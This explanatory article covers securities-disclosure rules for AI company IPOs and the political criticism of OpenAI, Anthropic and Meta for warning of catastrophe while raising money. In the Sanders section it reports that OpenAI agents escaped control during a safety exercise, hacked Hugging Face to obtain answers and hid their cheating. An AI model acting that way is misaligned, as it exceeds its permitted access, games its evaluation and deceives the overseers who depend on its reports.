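# Political criticism of AI companies that warn of extinction while selling shares

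## What the law requires a company to tell investors before it sells shares

In 2026 the leaders and staff of the largest AI companies warned that the technology they were building could kill everyone, while the same companies raised record sums from investors and prepared to sell shares to the public. Politicians in both US parties attacked the companies for doing both. Some saw the warnings as a money grab or a bid for favorable regulation, while others believed them and asked the companies to stop. Within a single fortnight around the start of June, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings about the pace of AI, released new models and filed papers to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

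Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated mission of benefiting humanity (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). OpenAI, its older rival, makes ChatGPT and is controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

US securities law requires a company to describe whatever might ruin the investment it is selling. This partly explains the odd situation of a company telling people that its product might kill them and then offering them shares in it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would write it up.

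The warnings refer to both existential and catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse, while a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as an engineered epidemic that killed millions of people. Anthropic's offering document uses both terms in the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," which Tangermann (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The difference matters to investors because courts, regulators and shareholders would still exist after a catastrophe.

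### From confidential draft to first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company to register the shares before the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales. Most US companies do this on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, the document that offers the shares to investors.

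A company usually starts by submitting a draft S-1 confidentially, so that competitors cannot study its accounts while it is still deciding whether to go ahead. Congress opened this route to "emerging growth companies" in the JOBS Act of 2012, which Securities Law Blog discusses in *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*, and the SEC later extended it to larger companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft. Its two-paragraph notice gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not an offer to sell anything. OpenAI's draft became public a week later through ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By August, however, its finance chief was telling staff to expect a listing in 2027, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*.

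SEC staff read the draft and send written comments. The company answers them and amends the document, often several times. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear, not whether the shares are a good buy or the business ought to exist. The agency's power to halt an offering applies mainly when the documents are misleading.

A company must publicly file its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where executives and banks pitch the shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's filing was public by October 26, when Stanciuc (2026) described it in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic announced a price range in November, and Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* put the planned proceeds at around $61 billion.

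The SEC then declares the registration statement effective. The company may sell shares from that moment, and the statement must be true at that moment. The company and its banks settle the final price at about the same time (SEC rules let them leave it out of the prospectus until then). Anthropic set its price on November 18, above what the market had expected, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*. Trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The offer price was $83 and the first trade was at $111.50, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. A company collects only the offer price, less the banks' fees, so the extra $28.50 went to whoever sold a share that morning.

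### The risk-factor rule

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules for registration statements and annual reports, requires every S-1 to have a section headed "Risk Factors." In it, the company must discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky" (FindLaw, *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*). Each risk gets its own subheading, and the company must explain concisely, in plain English, how the risk affects the business or the shares.

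The main difficulty is judging what counts as "material." A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. In 2020, the SEC changed the rule to require companies to disclose "material" factors instead of the "most significant" ones. Its aim, as quoted in the National Law Review, was to focus companies on risks "to which reasonable investors would attach importance."

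When an event may never happen, courts also weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. The Supreme Court adopted that test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks. Under this test, a small probability can be material if the harm is large enough, and extinction is the largest harm possible. A company whose leaders put the chance of extinction well above zero would have trouble arguing that it need not tell investors about the risk.

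Item 105 also discourages generic risks, which could apply to any company or any offering. A company that wants to list them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors." According to Bond Dealers of America's *Risk factor disclosure in municipal offerings*, the SEC took this step after finding that risk sections had grown long and told investors little about the particular offering. Extinction is a specific risk for an AI developer in that the company is saying its own products might contribute to it. It could also be read as the most generic risk, because it would wipe out every company's shares. The more ordinary consequences are specific to the developer too: regulators may step in, victims of a smaller accident may sue, and the company may decide to hold back a profitable model.

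If the risk section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front, in bullets or numbered statements. Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, so it had to include a summary.

Ninety pages suggests that the 2020 changes have done little to shorten these sections. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and a senior colleague also consider risk factors excessively long and defensive. They suggested a standard list of baseline risks, or some protection from lawsuits for companies that write less. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) describes one version of that protection, which would shield companies from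 shareholder suits over failing to report how highly publicized events affected them.

### Why lawyers disclose too much

The defensiveness has a legal cause. Section 11 of the Securities Act, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. A buyer does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. A buyer also generally does not have to show reliance on the document, unless the purchase came after the company had published earnings covering at least a year from the effective date. A buyer who already knew the truth has no claim.

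Investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the registration statement, every director and every underwriter (the banks that sell the shares). Accountants and other experts are liable for the parts they certified. A director or a bank can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said. The standard is the care expected of "a prudent man in the management of his own property." The company has no such defense, so it can be liable for an honest mistake even if it checked the document carefully.

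The offer price limits damages under Section 11. If someone bought an Anthropic share at $111.50 on the first morning, the shares later fell to $60, and the buyer sued while still holding, the court would measure damages from the $83 offer price. The buyer could then recover at most $23 of the $51.50 lost. The defendants could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the misstatement caused part of the fall. While the shares trade above $83, a buyer who still holds them has no Section 11 damages. Even so, in an offering as large as the one Anthropic planned, the most the company could owe is tens of billions of dollars.

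Section 12(a)(2) applies to whoever sells the shares by means of a prospectus or an oral communication, including what executives say at a road show. The buyer can return the shares and get the price back with interest, less any income received on them, or can claim damages if they have already sold the shares. Here the seller does have a defense if it can prove that it did not know of the error and could not have found it with reasonable care. Under both sections, buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the error or should have, and within three years of the offering or sale. The Act voids any waiver of these rights.

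In 1995, Congress gave established public companies some protection when they make forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. Under this safe harbor, now in the U.S. Code as *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable in a private suit under the Act for a forecast that turns out wrong if it labeled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the people responsible knew the statement was false. The safe harbor does not protect a company going public, because it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO.

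Such a company can still rely on "bespeaks caution," a doctrine developed by judges, under which a court reads a forecast together with the warnings around it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls it an important line of defense where the statutory protection is missing, provided that the warnings are sufficient and the company did not intend to deceive. The doctrine matters a great deal to an AI developer because so much of what it sells investors is a forecast. Investors who value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars are paying mostly for products and revenue that do not exist yet. If those fail to appear and investors sue, the company's lawyers will cite the risk factors in its defense.

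So companies have a strong incentive to disclose risks. Adding one takes a paragraph, while leaving one out could in the worst case cost the company everything it raised. Once a company's executives have said publicly that AI might end humanity, the company would risk a claim of omission if its prospectus didn't mention the possibility. The suits that lawyers worry about would follow a lesser disaster, or a government crackdown, that made the share price collapse. An extinction warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence about what the company's leaders believe, because a cynical company with competent lawyers would include it just as a sincere one would.

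### The quiet period

Investors are meant to decide on the basis of the prospectus, so during the "quiet period" around a share sale, the law also limits public statements by the company that could increase demand for its shares. Section 5(c) of the Securities Act prohibits offers before the company files its registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly to include publicity that could increase demand. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". After the filing, the company may pitch the shares in person and through the prospectus, but it may not complete a sale until the SEC declares the registration effective. A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so Anthropic was under the stricter pre-filing rules throughout the summer of 2026 and into October.

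There are several exceptions:

- Rule 135 permits a bare notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic cited it in its June announcement.
- Under the "testing the waters" rules a company may sound out large institutional investors before or after it files.
- Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before filing, if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from circulating later.
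- Rule 169 lets a private company keep publishing the kind of factual business information that it regularly gives to customers and suppliers. Rule 168 is a wider version for companies that already report to the SEC, and it also covers forecasts.

These exceptions may grow. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed a large package of changes to registered offerings, which Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg describe in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. The package would broaden Rules 163A, 168 and 169 to allow more of a company's ordinary communication around an offering, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). A week later, Atkins argued that the way businesses talk to employees, customers and investors has changed almost beyond recognition since the SEC last updated the rules more than 20 years ago, according to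 Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

The best-known case of a possible breach involved Google. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave *Playboy* an interview on April 22, 2004, a week before the company filed, CBS News reported. The magazine ran it in its September issue, just as Google was about to sell its shares. Securities lawyers doubted that holding the interview before the filing would help, because the founders knew at the time that a filing was imminent. *Google to Playboy* (2004), a blog post for securities lawyers, describes how Google then made the interview part of its offering document. In the seventh amendment to its S-1, Google reprinted the whole interview as an appendix and added a risk factor in which it corrected three of the founders' statements and conceded that the interview might have violated Section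 5.

Google denied that it had broken the rules but warned that it might have to buy back shares at the original price for a year after any violation, according to Search Engine Journal. Section 12(a)(1) lets buyers undo a purchase if the seller broke the registration rules, even if nothing the seller said was false. The sale went ahead, as Pinsent Masons' *Google's Playboy boob does not upset IPO* reported, and the SEC decided the following January not to pursue charges, according to MediaPost's *Google Off Hook For Playboy Interview* (2005).

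None of these rules forbids a chief executive to talk about the dangers of AI while preparing an IPO, but doing so may still carry legal risk. The exemption in Rule 169 covers factual information, and a prediction about what AI will do to humanity is hard to describe as factual. A warning about how powerful a technology will become can also advertise it, even though telling people that a product could kill them is not an obvious way to sell shares.

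## The charge of regulatory capture, from the 2023 Senate hearings to mid-2026

Critics suspected AI companies of profiting from their own warnings before the companies planned to go public. In 2023 the suspected benefit was regulation that would favor them. "Regulatory capture" means that an industry or firm shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A company that frightens Congress into passing strict rules may gain an advantage if it can afford to follow them and its smaller rivals can't.

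The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

### Altman asks for a license

OpenAI's Sam Altman testified at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the field's claims, testified with him. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

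Extinction came up only briefly. Blumenthal read out an older statement in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet told the senators what was.

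Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape from the company's control. Independent experts would audit the results. IBM's Montgomery didn't want a new agency and asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

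Some senators found Altman's enthusiasm for regulation odd. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who liked the idea of licenses, asked Altman why he was "so willing to have an agency." Altman replied that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

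That answer dealt with the simplest personal motive, but OpenAI still had investors. Marcus had already told the senators that the company was largely beholden to Microsoft. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that a few corporations would control the technology, citing Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and Google's backing of Anthropic. Altman agreed that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in this but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch.

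The capture argument came up when Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company couldn't. Marcus then used the term "regulatory capture" and described rules that achieve nothing except keeping small companies out. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

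Still, the hearing was friendly. Marcus said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him, and Blumenthal called the industry's willingness to take part genuine. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, was more critical. In the institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing*, she found it ironic that people who voiced concern about harms were "rapidly releasing into commercial use" the technology. Her complaint is close to the one that politicians made in 2026, although the companies were not yet selling shares to the public when she made it.

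### Amodei and Google's stake

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified on July 25, alongside the academic computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, records that he mentioned a long-term risk that autonomous models might threaten humanity. But he spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require expert knowledge that textbooks and search engines don't supply. Anthropic had found that AI could already fill in some of these steps, though unreliably, and Amodei saw a substantial risk that it would fill in all of them within two to three years.

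He asked Congress to require safety tests before a new model's release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He also wanted tighter control of the supply chain for AI chips and more money for research on testing, because nobody yet knew how to detect everything a model might do. He was open to either a new agency or an existing one running the tests, as long as it happened fast.

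Hawley began with Anthropic's funding, citing press reports that Google had invested $300 million in the company for a stake of at least 10 percent. Amodei said that this sounded broadly correct. He added that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. Hawley asked whether Anthropic, which trained its model not to produce misinformation, also told it not to help massive companies make a profit. He feared that Google would build the model into its search engine and use it to hold people's attention. Hawley questioned whom Anthropic's technology would enrich, but he did not suggest that Amodei had exaggerated the danger of bioweapons to get rules passed.

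Blumenthal also asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei had no objection to small and medium-sized ones, and thought that even the largest released so far posed fairly limited risks. He worried about future frontier models, which he said were heading "down a very dangerous path," because a developer that has given a model away can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Critics quoted that remark against him three years later.

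### How a warning could become a barrier

The capture argument has three steps. A company's warnings alarm the public and legislators, and the legislators then require licenses or tests. Those requirements cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. All three steps have to hold for warnings to put competitors at a disadvantage this way, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that the companies created legislators' alarm, critics would need evidence that legislators would not have been alarmed anyway. Blumenthal told the witnesses at the July 2023 hearing that their warnings ought to give Congress an impetus to act. But only one of the three, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, represented a company. The other two were professors, and they asked for at least as much regulation as he did. Bengio wanted licenses for AI developers, and Russell supported licensing, outside testing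 and a national agency. Their testimony makes it hard to argue that the companies created the fear, though companies could profit from a well-founded fear as easily as from an invented one.

Evidence for the second step would be a licensing or testing law that legislators passed at the companies' urging. Congress never created the agency Altman proposed, and Altman stopped asking for strict rules. In May 2025, he and three other technology executives urged the Senate to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as a notable shift for some of them. If OpenAI had planned to use licensing to shut out rivals, it was strange to drop the plan just when the company had grown large enough to benefit most. A cynic could answer that Altman told each Congress what it wanted to hear. That would count against his sincerity in 2023, but it would also make a long-running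 capture strategy less likely.

The third step depends on fixed costs. Suppose that testing a model costs any company $5 million. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for one with $10 million. Good evidence would be real compliance costs for companies of different sizes, or startups that gave up after a rule took effect. An exemption for small developers could prevent most of the damage, and Altman had suggested one in 2023. He wanted strict licensing only above a threshold, so that startups, researchers and open-source projects could continue under lighter rules. The threshold could be based on the computing power used in training or, as he preferred, on the model's capabilities.

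Even if a rule hurt small rivals, that would not prove that a company had asked for it in order to hurt them. Without internal documents, the best evidence is which rules each company supported and who had to obey them.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The most prominent accusation came on October 14, 2025, from David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI "czar." *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature," whereas Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based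 on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Senator Ted Cruz later accused the companies of rent-seeking, or pursuing profit through political favor.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said the company was committed to speaking honestly about risks and benefits, and he agreed with recent comments by Vice President JD Vance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that he objected to "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's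 policies and pointed out that it had publicly praised some of President Trump's executive orders. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as writing that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics." He also stressed Anthropic's support for startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

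Much of this defended Anthropic's loyalty to the administration, which does little to answer a charge of capture. The company's record on legislation is a better test. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled having mixed feelings about the bill because he feared that detailed requirements written too early would create busywork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic then supported laws that mostly required companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote that it helped pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and later SB 315 in Illinois.

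Sacks was right that Anthropic had promoted state regulation, and Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks before Sacks's post. The damage to startups is harder to see, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI but no ten-person startup. New York's law uses the same figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

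A narrower charge than the one Sacks made against Anthropic remains plausible. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, so a law requiring every large developer to publish one would cost it less than it would cost a large competitor without one. That might give Anthropic an edge over other large developers.

It is also hard to argue that Anthropic had captured the federal government. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was in Washington in December 2025 trying to repair relations with the White House, and that he met administration officials and senators from both parties.

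### The June 2026 essay and the "Armageddon" reply

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 11, 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced that it had submitted its draft registration statement. He argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that the risks had now arrived. He cited as an example Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

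Amodei modeled the proposed rules on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten all of humanity, in which case even stricter rules might be necessary. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay and planned to spend substantial money supporting it.

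The following day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The department did not act under the system Amodei had proposed, but its order showed that a government with the power to restrict AI models may use it first on the company that asked for regulation.

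Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, made the case for capture in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026). He quoted the passage about nuclear materials and argued that Amodei's rules would entrench Anthropic whatever his motives. Miller said that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person startup could not staff a complicated compliance program. He also argued that restrictions on open-source models would push small firms out of the market and leave business customers to buy access from companies like Anthropic. Miller also criticized Amodei's support for limits on chip exports, which he said had led China to build up its own chip industry. This objection has little to do with capture, since the limits apply to sales abroad and give Anthropic no advantage over an American startup, though it may be a good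 reason to oppose them.

Miller did not mention the computing threshold. A ten-person startup that builds an app or trains a modest model would fall below any threshold meant for frontier models and would not need to test anything. Miller also quoted Amodei's 2023 remark about the "very dangerous path" but left out the part where Amodei accepted smaller open-source models. Amodei had told the Senate that the open models that worried him came from much larger entities that could spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

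Miller's point about customers is stronger, because an exemption doesn't fully answer it. Many startups build their products on large open models that someone else paid to train. If the government blocked the release of the next one, the rules wouldn't apply to those startups directly, but they would lose a cheap supplier and might have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI instead. Open models would also have particular trouble passing the tests, since their developers can't withdraw them if something goes wrong. Whether that is a legitimate safety concern or a convenient way to remove cheap competition depends on how dangerous the models are, which the tests are supposed to find out.

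The choice of threshold also matters. The state laws that Anthropic backed reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, while Amodei's essay proposed a threshold based on computing power. A new company that had raised a few billion dollars to train a frontier model but had hardly any customers would escape the heaviest duties in California, yet still have to pass the tests Amodei proposed. There is a good safety reason to include such a company, since it could be as dangerous as Anthropic if its model were as capable, but it is also the kind of newcomer that Anthropic has most reason to fear.

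## Bernie Sanders's letter of August 2026: keep your promises and pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thought people had good reason to be frightened of AI, whereas David Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening them to get the rules it wanted. On August 10, 2026, Sanders (2026) sent a two-page letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. All three companies had promised to stop or slow down if their technology became too dangerous, and Sanders told them it was time to do so.

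### The case for a pause

Sanders opened with news from the previous few weeks. Researchers had used AI to create new viruses, and he warned that such work could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. An OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked into another company's computers. Anthropic and Meta had then reported similar escapes after internal reviews.

The virus example is weaker than it sounds. The researchers designed bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, in controlled research, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026). Sanders reasonably worried about what such methods could do "in the wrong hands," but the work doesn't show that AI can design a virus that makes people sick.

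The OpenAI incident supports his argument better because it was a failure of control that had already happened, so Sanders did not need anyone to accept a forecast about future machines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of the company's AI agents broke out during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

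He also quoted the head of the CIA, who called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons." ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026) identifies the CIA head as John Ratcliffe. But the letter never mentions extinction. The only harm Sanders quantified, tens of millions of deaths, would be a catastrophic risk and not an existential one.

Sanders's strongest support came from the companies' own employees. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sanders described this as a call for "a pause button." But the employees wanted an international mechanism because they believed no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage,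 according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026). Sanders asked three companies to stop at the same time, which partly meets that concern but would still have left Google, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers free to continue.

Sanders told the companies, "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words. Pause AI development." He wrote that he and his colleagues in the Senate would take appropriate action if the companies did not.

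Sanders took the companies' warnings as true and objected to what the companies were doing despite them. He made the reasoning more explicit in September. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control it is irresponsible" to let them build more advanced products. This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint, and a company can't easily answer both. Convincing evidence that Amodei fears AI weakens the charge of fear-mongering, but it also makes it harder to explain to Sanders why Anthropic keeps building it.

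### The pledges and their conditions

Sanders accused the companies of "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and quoted one commitment from each. The quotations are close to the originals, but two of the three leave out important conditions. Two of the companies had also rewritten their policies before he sent the letter.

Anthropic's pledge comes from the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they could be, and set safety procedures for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the procedures "for the corresponding ASL." Sanders cut those last four words, which makes the pledge sound like a promise to stop whenever safety in general falls behind.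 The full pledge applies only when a model reaches a particular level and Anthropic can't meet that level's requirements. The "and/or" also meant that Anthropic could sometimes keep the promise by delaying a release while it continued to develop the model.

Still, Sanders did not exaggerate how much importance Anthropic had given the pledge. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company said the pledge was perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

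The larger problem for Sanders is that Anthropic had withdrawn this promise in February 2026, according to Berkemeyer, in *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’*. Anthropic (2026) dates version 3.0 of the policy to February 24 of that year. Sanders gave the year of the original pledge but did not mention the withdrawal, so he was asking Amodei to keep a promise that Anthropic had withdrawn almost six months earlier. He could have made the sharper complaint that the company dropped its promise to pause just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

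Sanders quoted Meta's 2025 pledge word for word up to the point where Meta said it would "stop development," and left out only the end of the sentence, about further measures. The quotation does not include a condition from elsewhere in the document, where Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several scenarios that could end in catastrophe. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized this test as unclear and very narrow. If a rival's model or a small group of human experts could also help design a bioweapon, Meta might argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything. A model also had to provide all of the capabilities the threat required, so one that helped with a single important step would not count.

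Meta had replaced this document too, with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a test that more models could meet. But it removed the statement that it would stop development from the sentence Sanders quoted, which now commits the company only to the measures listed in a table.

OpenAI pledged in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, until strong safeguards were in place. "Critical" is the framework's highest level of dangerous capability. Sanders included both the threshold and the safeguards condition in his summary.

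OpenAI had also come closest to meeting them. The week before the letter, it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because its evaluators could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The Next Web called this the first time that a major lab had voluntarily held back a model over cyber risk. But the evaluators had not confirmed that Astra had those capabilities, and OpenAI delayed the release without halting development.

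Sanders declared that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold." In support he cited the CIA director's remarks, which show that a senior official was alarmed but not that any model had met a company's definition of "critical." Under the companies' policies, only their own assessments could trigger a halt, so on a strict reading Sanders did not prove that any company had broken a promise. Read that way, though, the promises gave outsiders little assurance, because each company decided for itself whether the conditions for a halt had been met and could rewrite its promise before they were.

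### What Sanders said about money

Sanders wrote very little about money in the letter. He complained that the companies were "investing tens of billions of dollars" in a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control, but he did not ask where the money came from. He did not mention profits, investors or share sales, although Anthropic had announced its draft registration statement ten weeks earlier and OpenAI's was also public knowledge.

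He had been blunter earlier. In December 2025 he named Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel and said, "They are doing it to get richer and even more powerful," according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. Of the four, only Zuckerberg later received the letter. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centers, and he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

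In June he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the bill would give the public "a direct ownership stake." This proposal is in tension with the demand for a pause, because a government that owned a large part of Anthropic would lose money if Anthropic stopped developing models. Sanders might answer that a public owner could also use its shares to vote for caution.

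In all of these statements, Sanders objected to a few rich men controlling AI and profiting from it. He did not suggest that they had invented or exaggerated the danger to attract investors. Suggesting this would have hurt his case, which depended on the warnings being true.

### How the companies responded

None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web reported on the letter that day. The following weekend, Amodei posted on X to defend Anthropic's approach to regulation and the way it talks about risk, but Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, treats the post as part of Amodei's dispute with Sacks. Kahn's column also reported that OpenAI, one of the letter's recipients, paused training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face hack, not at Sanders's request.

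On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders's office said none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words." That was harsh on OpenAI, which had delayed a model and paused training. But OpenAI released Astra the same day, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that roughly equals human reasoning. That week, Altman said OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security," Common Dreams reported. Nine days after the release, Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down.

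### The bill to ban superintelligence

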